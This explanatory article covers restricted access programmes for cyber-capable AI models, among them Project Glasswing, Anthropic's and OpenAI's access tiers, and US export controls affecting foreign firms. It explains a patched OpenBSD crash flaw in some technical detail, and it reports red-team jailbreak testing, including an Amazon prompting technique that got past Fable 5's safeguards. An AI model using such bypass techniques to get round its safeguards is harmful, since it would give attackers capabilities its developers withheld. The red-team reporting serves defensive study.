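# Admitting foreign firms to restricted testing groups for dangerous AI models

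## What restricted testing groups are and why developers create them

A restricted testing group is a set of vetted organisations that an AI developer allows to use a model, or a version of one, that it has not released to the public. Members may be software companies, banks, charities that maintain free software, universities or government laboratories. Some use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, while others measure how much harm it could do or look for ways around its protections. The best-known example is Project Glasswing, which the American AI company Anthropic set up in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and attacking flaws in software.

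People disagree about whether such a group should include foreign firms. Software made in one country runs in many others, so a foreign firm that repairs its own code may protect people abroad as well. But with early access, the firm, and perhaps its government, also learns how to attack systems that nobody has repaired yet.

### Dual-use models and software flaws

Developers restrict a model when they think it is dangerously dual-use, meaning that the ability that makes it useful also makes it harmful. Finding flaws in software is one example. A flaw that weakens security is called a vulnerability, or a zero-day if the software's maker doesn't know about it and so has no fix. An exploit is a program or set of inputs that uses a vulnerability to do something the maker never intended, such as crashing a machine or taking control of it. A patch is a code change that removes the vulnerability.

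One flaw that Mythos Preview found shows how closely related repairing software and attacking it are. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traced it to a feature added in 1998 to OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. When one computer sends data to another over the internet, it numbers the bytes, and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD's core keeps a list of the gaps. It checks that the end of each reported range is plausible, but not the start. If a single report both closes the only gap on the list and reveals a new one, the system tries to attach the new entry to the one it has just deleted, and the machine crashes.

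No genuine report can do both, because its starting number would have to be below the gap and above the highest byte acknowledged so far. But the numbers have only 32 bits, so they return to zero after reaching their maximum. OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result, so a false starting number about two billion (2^31) away from the real range passes both comparisons. Anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine could use this flaw to crash it remotely. From this account, a maintainer can learn which check is missing and an attacker which message to send. OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched the flaw, which was 27 years old. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000.

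Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for this work. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, which help the model both patch software and attack it. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Starting from vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites this advance from finding flaws to building complete attacks as a primary reason for the restricted rollout.

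Publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers, so people who find flaws practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and withhold the details for a fixed time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) describes the convention as 90 days from discovery or, if a patch appears sooner, around 45 days after the patch. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. A member of a testing group can therefore know about weaknesses for weeks or months while others are still running the affected software.

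### From staged release to structured access

Developers were holding back models as early as 2019. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions. It had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, also called weights. OpenAI released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, and wanted to learn from the smaller models before releasing the larger ones.

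In the meantime, four American research institutions studied GPT-2 under partnerships with OpenAI. Some signed a legal agreement and received the model, while others could sample text from it through a secure interface. Cornell University examined how easily the model's text misled readers, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting machine-written text. The four institutions were already a small testing group, although they had no systems of their own to repair.

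OpenAI found little evidence of misuse, and it also found that outsiders could build comparable models. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish the result. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI's head start, the time between a group's first access to a model and when outsiders have a comparable one, had lasted less than nine months.

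It was already an open question in 2021 who should pick the early users. That year, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral "staged release board", partly because testers chosen by a developer may fear losing access if they share unflattering results.

Staged release ends with everyone able to obtain the model. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford described an arrangement that need not, in which the developer keeps the model on its own or a cloud provider's servers and approved users send requests to it without receiving the weights. Shevlane compared this hosted access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access needs controls on use, which determine who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from altering the model or rebuilding it without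 those limits. A developer that hands over the weights loses both kinds of control, since the recipient can retrain the model to do what the developer trained it to avoid.

In 2022, Stability AI began by offering hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

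A developer can cut off a user's access to a hosted model at any time, but it cannot take back what the user has already learned, and Shevlane pointed out that recipients pass information on easily. This is a serious weakness of hosted access for a group that looks for software flaws, because the findings leave the server as ordinary text.

### The launch of Project Glasswing

Glasswing used hosted access for a model that its developer considered too dangerous to offer generally. Fortune had already reported the model's existence in March, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, recounts that Anthropic had accidentally made a draft announcement public.

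Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its restricted testing group together on 7 April 2026. The launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. Giving the model to defenders first would let them start securing the most important systems before comparable models became widely available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, says the company restricted access because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, not because its safety policy required it. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts this decision, for which Anthropic could point to a specific danger, with OpenAI's decision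 in 2019 to delay GPT-2 as a general precaution, without knowing what the model could do.

The statement named twelve organisations: Anthropic; the large cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the network equipment maker Cisco; Apple; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. All twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could scan their own code and open-source code. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Members accessed the model through Anthropic's interface or the clouds of Amazon, Google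 and Microsoft.

Members also worked under unusually loose safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests). Anthropic sorted risky requests into three categories: uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; uses that are sometimes innocent but could do great harm, such as developing an exploit; and common uses with some potential for harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities. It monitored all three, but for this group it didn't block requests based on automatic flags, because defenders need to make many of the same requests as attackers. Preventing misuse therefore depended heavily on choosing trustworthy members.

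Anthropic wrote that governments "across the world" had essential roles to play in the work, and that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Involving many governments favours a wide membership, but keeping that lead is a reason to be selective about which countries' firms to admit.

### What members do

Most Glasswing members repair their own systems. By 22 May, about 50 partners and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

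Bugs have been found faster than maintainers have fixed them. Of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic estimated it had reported to open-source maintainers, 75 had patches by that date, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. A member that can fix its own code is therefore more useful than one that can only report more bugs. The case for admitting a foreign firm in this role depends on what it maintains and how many people rely on it. Anthropic applied a similar measure when it added about 150 organisations in June. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

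Other organisations measure how dangerous a model is, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did for Mythos Preview. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result shows that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version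 finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

A foreign tester of this kind offers skill and independence from the developer, and it does not need important software of its own. A few such testers may be enough, since each further measurement of the same model is likely to add less than the one before.

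Testers can also attack the safeguards. This became pressing in June, when Anthropic launched the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the public, has strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing members, has some of them lifted. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to a weaker model. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the safeguards across a broad range of requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial.

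Testers can attack safeguards without access to the unguarded model. Because a foreign tester can work on the version the public will receive, admitting one is easier to defend than admitting a firm that needs Mythos 5. The main thing the tester could leak is a successful method of attack, which would be useful to anyone with an account.

### Main events from April 2026

VKTR, a technology news site, reported that an unauthorised group had gained access to the model within days of the launch. In June, a US export order barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic then restored the models in stages (Constellation Research, *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*; Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic was not the only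 developer to restrict access, as OpenAI received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
| April | An unauthorised group reportedly gains access to Mythos Preview | VKTR |
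| 13 May | AISI reports that a newer version completes both of its simulated attacks | Shah |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports more than ten thousand serious flaws found | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the group to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic shuts them off for everyone | Anthropic |
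| 26 June | Anthropic restores Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations | Constellation Research |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the export controls | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide | Anthropic |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens a verification programme with three access tiers and moves Glasswing members into one of them | Anthropic |

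## How members are chosen and what each stage allows

Anthropic has admitted organisations to its testing group in two ways. It chose the members of Project Glasswing itself, considering how much damage an attack on their software could do. Since October 2026, security teams have also been able to apply for access to its Mythos models through a verification programme, where they must prove their identity and, for riskier work, their competence. A foreign firm may be a strong candidate under only one of these methods.

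### Selection for Project Glasswing

In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing. They came from more than 15 countries, and most provide critical infrastructure to many other countries as well. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that the first group had covered poorly. Many were companies or non-profits whose code governments and other organisations rely on.

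According to Anthropic, a successful attack on any of these members' code could be catastrophic. Its estimate that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people applied to "most partners", so not every candidate had to meet that figure. Even as a rough guide, the figure favours some foreign firms over others. A company whose hospital software runs on several continents could reach it, but the grid operator of a country with ten million people could do so only if a failure there spread across borders.

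Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it received access. Anthropic planned the expansion after several weeks of work with existing members, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, and it intended to include overseas organisations in later rounds. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described further growth of Glasswing as a collaboration with the US government, focused on protectors of critical infrastructure with strict security controls.

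Choosing members one by one is slow, and Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. An application process can handle far more of them than individual selection can.

### From application to removal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access, covering the company's Opus and Sonnet models, until 6 October, when Anthropic introduced three tiers. Each tier has its own entry conditions, permitted tasks and security duties. Defense Access is for protecting systems, Red Team Access is for attacking them with the owner's permission, and Specialized Access is for attacking the most critical systems, also with the owner's permission.

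An owner or administrator of the organisation's account applies for everyone, explaining what the security team does and how it will use the model. The organisation supplies its legal name, address and business registration number. The person applying needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards, so this step alone does not keep foreigners out.

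Applicants must next show that they are competent. For Defense Access, a description of the work is enough. For Red Team Access, a company with its own testers must show that it runs a serious security programme, that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and that the team is skilled. An outside testing firm can rely on a professional credential or proof of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

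Applicants also formally declare that they have certain security controls. Anthropic can check some of these itself. For example, its console shows whether a team has turned off API keys, the password-like strings that programs use to reach the model. Background checks on staff are much harder to verify from outside, so Anthropic relies on applicants to report them honestly.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each application in depth with the US government. An applicant that qualifies for a lower tier can use it while waiting for a decision on a higher one. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

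On most products, an administrator has to assign the tier to particular roles or to a workspace (a separate area of the account with its own users) after approval before it takes effect. An organisation that uses Mythos through a cloud provider waits about five more business days.

Anthropic then keeps data from the member's use of the models to check for misuse. Automated systems flag possible misuse, and people can review the flags. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

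### What the three tiers allow

All three tiers include the same models, among them Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added after the October launch. Only the safeguards differ.

A team with Defense Access can analyse malicious software, respond to break-ins and confirm that a reported vulnerability is real. Red Team Access also allows penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and developing exploits and other offensive tools. Specialized Access covers the same kind of testing on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that transfer money between banks, as well as research into the most severe techniques. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with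 a stated malicious purpose. The programme does not change safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

Defense Access has no default limit on users. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25. In these two tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application, and in Anthropic's console every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit. If a team exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users is back within the limit.

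The security requirements also grow. Defense Access members must currently use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they must use a second proof that a fake website cannot capture, such as a hardware key, and may no longer use long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends short-lived credentials that a program receives by proving its identity. Red Team members must also use company accounts and devices, control outgoing network traffic and run background checks. Specialized members need single sign-on, which puts all their logins under central control, and managed devices with malware protection.

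Applicants for Specialized Access must explain which tasks they cannot complete with Red Team Access, but Anthropic does not list a good record in Defense Access as evidence for a higher tier. The tiers therefore sort members more by the work they need to do than by trust they have earned in the programme, and a well-documented foreign firm can apply for Red Team Access on its first day.

Data retention may be a greater obstacle for foreign members than for American ones. If a national grid operator asked the model about weaknesses in its control systems, a company in another country would hold a record of those weaknesses, and the operator's regulator might object. Organisations with an exemption can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic is also preparing a way for eligible organisations to store the records in cloud infrastructure they control.

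### OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's Fairwind

OpenAI has divided access in a similar way since the spring, first under the name Trusted Access for Cyber. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels with a user who asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but will not run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive, breaks into a test service and reports details of the machine.

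In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes with Red, completed 95.0%.

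Another of OpenAI's tests suggests that Blue does give a member extra help with attacks, though these figures show hardly any. In that test, ExploitBench, an AI agent has to turn a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. Under the standard limit of 300 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber. A model that refuses a blunt request for an attack may still do similar work when the task looks like research, so a low completion rate is weak evidence that a tier is safe to open widely.

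OpenAI has added another stage for its newest cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. The exploits could give someone with an ordinary account full control of a machine. OpenAI first offered the model to selected Red customers and planned to include the rest over the following weeks, but its access rules still require separate approval. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help prevent the model from exceeding that scope, but it should help less when users lie about what they have permission to test.

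The table compares the tiers in Anthropic's programme with those of OpenAI.

| Access tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Identity check, basic account security |
| Anthropic Red Team | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Evidence of competence, background checks, up to 75 users |
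| Anthropic Specialized | Organisations | Attack testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Authority to test such systems, review with the US government, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and adult individuals | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some general models | Identity and trust checks, review of intended use |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced testing and vulnerability research, including with GPT-5.6 Cyber | Separate approval from Blue |
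| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Daybreak Red | Vulnerability research and exploit development with the newest cybersecurity model | Further approval, verified security set-up |

The main difference is which models the lowest tier includes. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 even in Defense Access. At OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. A foreign firm limited to Blue therefore falls behind as OpenAI releases new models.

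OpenAI has also tightened some of its rules. In August it described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. Now individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red as an exception. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys. One of its criteria for judging applicants is how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. This could help a foreign firm whose software many people use, but it is vague enough to leave OpenAI a lot of discretion.

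Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program, introduced in September for governments and trusted partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Shao reports that the program offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cybersecurity guardrails. In October, Google released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to Fairwind members first (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*).

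Google DeepMind says in *Fairwind Program* that it checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Firms apply through their Google Cloud account team, so existing customers have an advantage. Members may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. They must track how employees use it and may not share or resell it.

### Using restricted models for clients

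Many organisations will never join a testing group but could still benefit from one through a security supplier. Anthropic considers this less risky than direct access. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert cannot prompt the model, and so cannot try to steer it towards an attack.

By default, approval under the Anthropic programme lets a member use the model only to work on its own systems and to look for flaws independently under the programme's rules. To serve clients, a member needs separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic approves managed services, in which the member's staff operate the model and review everything before the client receives it. It also approves defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, if Anthropic can retain the data. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt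 the model. Serving clients without approval is grounds for removal.

OpenAI bans client work under ordinary Daybreak access and sends security suppliers to a partner programme. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists the French firm Capgemini and the British firm NCC Group among the partners. Partners can use the models for penetration tests and other client work but cannot pass access on to the client.

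A hospital in Brazil could therefore have its software scanned and patched without joining the testing group. This weakens the case for admitting foreign firms that need only the results. Firms that write complex software or test other firms' software have a stronger claim to direct access, because they need to query the model and follow up on the results.

### Country and ownership rules

Neither Anthropic's verification rules nor OpenAI's Daybreak rules set a nationality requirement for members or their staff. The main restrictions are in the conditions for using the companies' products at all. Both companies publish lists of supported countries, and neither list has included China or Russia. A firm in an unsupported country cannot reach the security checks.

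In September 2025, Anthropic went further and barred companies whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported country, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. One of Anthropic's reasons was home-state compulsion, a government's power to make a firm hand over what it knows. For example, a subsidiary in Singapore might have to obey demands made of its parent in Beijing.

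Electricity networks show how the rule could work. State Grid, a Chinese state-owned company, bought 60% of the parent of Jemena, an Australian energy network, in 2014. That stake would make Jemena ineligible even though Australia is a supported country. State Grid also bought 25% of REN, which runs Portugal's grid, in 2012. That is below the 50% line, so REN's eligibility would depend on whether the stake gave State Grid control.

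The rule applies to a company's owners, not its employees, so a Chinese engineer at a French firm can pass it but an Australian engineer at a Chinese-owned firm cannot. The US order of June 2026 instead excluded people for being foreign nationals. A government may therefore still shut out a firm that meets a developer's rules.

OpenAI is also making plans country by country. It had offered American water utilities free credits and technical help after attacks on them, and it said in *Daybreak for frontline defenders* that it intended to extend its support for infrastructure defenders to "partner countries".

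### Whether the accepted credentials favour some countries

Admission rules can favour firms from particular countries even when nationality is not a criterion. An established testing firm needs one of several credentials to get Red Team Access from Anthropic. Two of the accepted accreditations come from government schemes. CHECK is a British scheme for firms that test public-sector systems, and FedRAMP 3PAO status is for firms that assess cloud services for US agencies. Few firms outside those countries have a reason to obtain either. CREST, which also accredits testing firms, began in Britain but now works internationally.

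Other credentials are open to almost anyone. A firm can use full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, or a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities and who found them. A small firm anywhere can earn such a credit by finding a flaw and reporting it responsibly. Anthropic asks for only one credential, so the British and American schemes give firms from those countries extra options without excluding others.

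Companies with their own red teams can similarly choose how to prove that they have a security programme. They can use the cybersecurity section that US rules require in listed companies' annual reports, a certificate for the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, or a SOC 2 report, which follows an American standard. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, also counts if it has been running for at least a year.

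The burden is less evenly spread. The certificates that Anthropic names for individual testers include the OSCP and GPEN, which come from American organisations, and a fee in dollars is harder to meet for a firm that charges its clients in Kenyan shillings. Background checks can also be harder outside the United States. EU data protection law, for example, allows a private employer to handle criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it. Large foreign companies can probably manage both, so small firms are likely to be the most disadvantaged.

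### Two foreign applicants

Suppose an Australian grid operator, owned by Australian investors, employs five security testers. It passes the country and ownership rules. If it also meets the account-security requirements, it could have Defense Access within days. Anthropic recommends this tier for most operators of critical infrastructure. The operator's first obstacle may be its own regulator, which might not want an American company to keep records of weaknesses in the grid.

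For Red Team Access, the operator can cite its legal security obligations as proof of a security programme. It must name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and provide certificates, published research or an edited test report. It must also show that it is listed in a register of its sector. Australia keeps its register of critical infrastructure confidential, so the operator would have to upload a document instead of linking to a public entry.

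An Australian grid operator would most likely be stopped at Specialized Access. Anthropic gives power grids as an example of what the tier is for, but running a grid does not qualify an applicant. The operator has to show which tests it cannot carry out with Red Team Access, then wait for a review that involves the US government and has no deadline. Its customer base alone would not have made it an obvious choice for Glasswing either, since Australia has fewer than 30 million people.

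A three-year-old penetration-testing firm in Nairobi with six employees can also get Defense Access quickly, but this covers only its own systems, and its business is testing other people's. For Red Team Access, it could use a recent CVE credit in the firm's name. Without such a credential, it needs at least two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and a client reference or an edited contract or report from the past year. If only the founder has a certificate, the application fails until a colleague passes an exam. The firm must also provide company-controlled devices and carry out background checks, which may be new expenses for a firm this small.

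Even then, the firm cannot use the model for clients until Anthropic approves its managed service, which takes about another week. Specialized Access would require authority to test something like a national power grid, which few six-person firms have. With OpenAI, the firm could apply for Blue or Red to protect its own systems, but client work would require a place in the partner programme. The partners OpenAI names are mostly large companies. If the Australian operator hired the Nairobi firm to test its grid with Mythos, the operator's approval would not cover the firm, which would have to submit its own application to Anthropic.

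## How governments decide which foreign firms may take part

A foreign firm can meet every condition that Anthropic or OpenAI sets and still lose access because of a US government decision. The government began to influence who uses restricted models in June 2026, when President Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which officials help developers choose their early users. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The ban lasted 18 days, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which had expected to join Project Glasswing in June, did not get Mythos 5 until September.

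### The executive order of 2 June

The voluntary scheme comes from the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It concerns "covered frontier models", meaning AI models whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold that agencies set through a classified testing process. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic espionage, decides which models exceed the threshold. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but a foreign firm has no right to see them.

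A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building falls into this category. If it does, the developer can let officials use it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner (an organisation cleared for early or less restricted access) receives it. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Under an earlier draft described by Politico, the government would have asked for up to 90 days of access, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

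Taking part is optional, and the order gives agencies no authority to create a compulsory licence for developing or releasing models. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that don't participate may find it harder to win government contracts or to become trusted partners themselves. A developer that wants government business therefore has a reason to drop a foreign candidate that officials dislike, even though no law requires it to.

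The order does not exclude foreign firms. Trusted partners are supposed to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and a German manufacturer whose equipment controls American water plants could do that. But the order never mentions allies. Its examples of organisations that should get help are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and it describes the whole effort as "America First". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, stresses that the US government sees a covered model before everyone else. Even a foreign firm that nobody objects to could therefore start a month after American officials.

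Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. They completed it in August but did not publish it, so foreign firms can only infer from what developers do how officials judge candidates. Anthropic described its August expansion of Glasswing as a collaboration with the US government, and since October the two have jointly reviewed every application for Anthropic's highest access tier. Anthropic has not announced a similar review for the lower tiers.

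### The export ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the order was a week old and the framework did not yet exist. Officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, and then used a mandatory measure.

They were concerned about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5, the public version. Researchers at Amazon had found a prompting technique that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this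 account and Anthropic's, which was that the technique was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find.

The technical evidence favours Anthropic's account. When Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration, every model it tested could produce the same result, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and found both extremely strong.

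The jailbreak was also a poor reason to remove foreign members from Glasswing. They were using Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards, and the Amazon report was about what unvetted users could get from Fable 5. The government would have needed evidence about a vetted foreign bank or software company, or at least about its country, to justify excluding it.

Commerce's letter, which reached Anthropic on 12 June, required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. A French company's American subsidiary would therefore count as American, but its French engineers would not. Anthropic's ownership rule depends instead on who controls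 the company.

The ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An American customer, for example, might have Indian or Canadian staff working through the same account. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A similar order could have the same effect today, because the company's verification programme collects identity documents only from the person who applies, not from the whole team.

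Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which found that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026). He dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 again at one of these organisations, but not at a French company.

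The exemption was easier to enforce than the original ban, because a developer knows which organisations are its customers but not their employees' nationalities. However, it did not help foreign firms. On the same day, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government on request. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) does not name the developer, but the description fits OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6.

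By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give designated government partners more early access to its models and safeguards, and to have its staff work alongside the government's testers. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats the reversal as one of several abrupt changes in US policy on advanced AI.

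Foreign users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July after the legal ban ended, but ending the ban did not open Mythos 5 to foreign organisations. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when to restore Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, domestic and international, so the government still had a say in who joined.

### Who kept the older Mythos Preview

The ban did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, the model Glasswing began with. Commerce named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in its letter, and Anthropic said on 12 June that the ban would not affect its other models. About 200 organisations, including the US government, had received the preview by then.

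Several firms told Bloomberg that they still had access to a Mythos model. Only Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos agreed to be named, according to Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. Anthropic declined to comment, and there is no public list of the others. The EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), which helps member states defend their networks, lost access, though reports differ on whether it had already begun using a Mythos model or had only been invited to.

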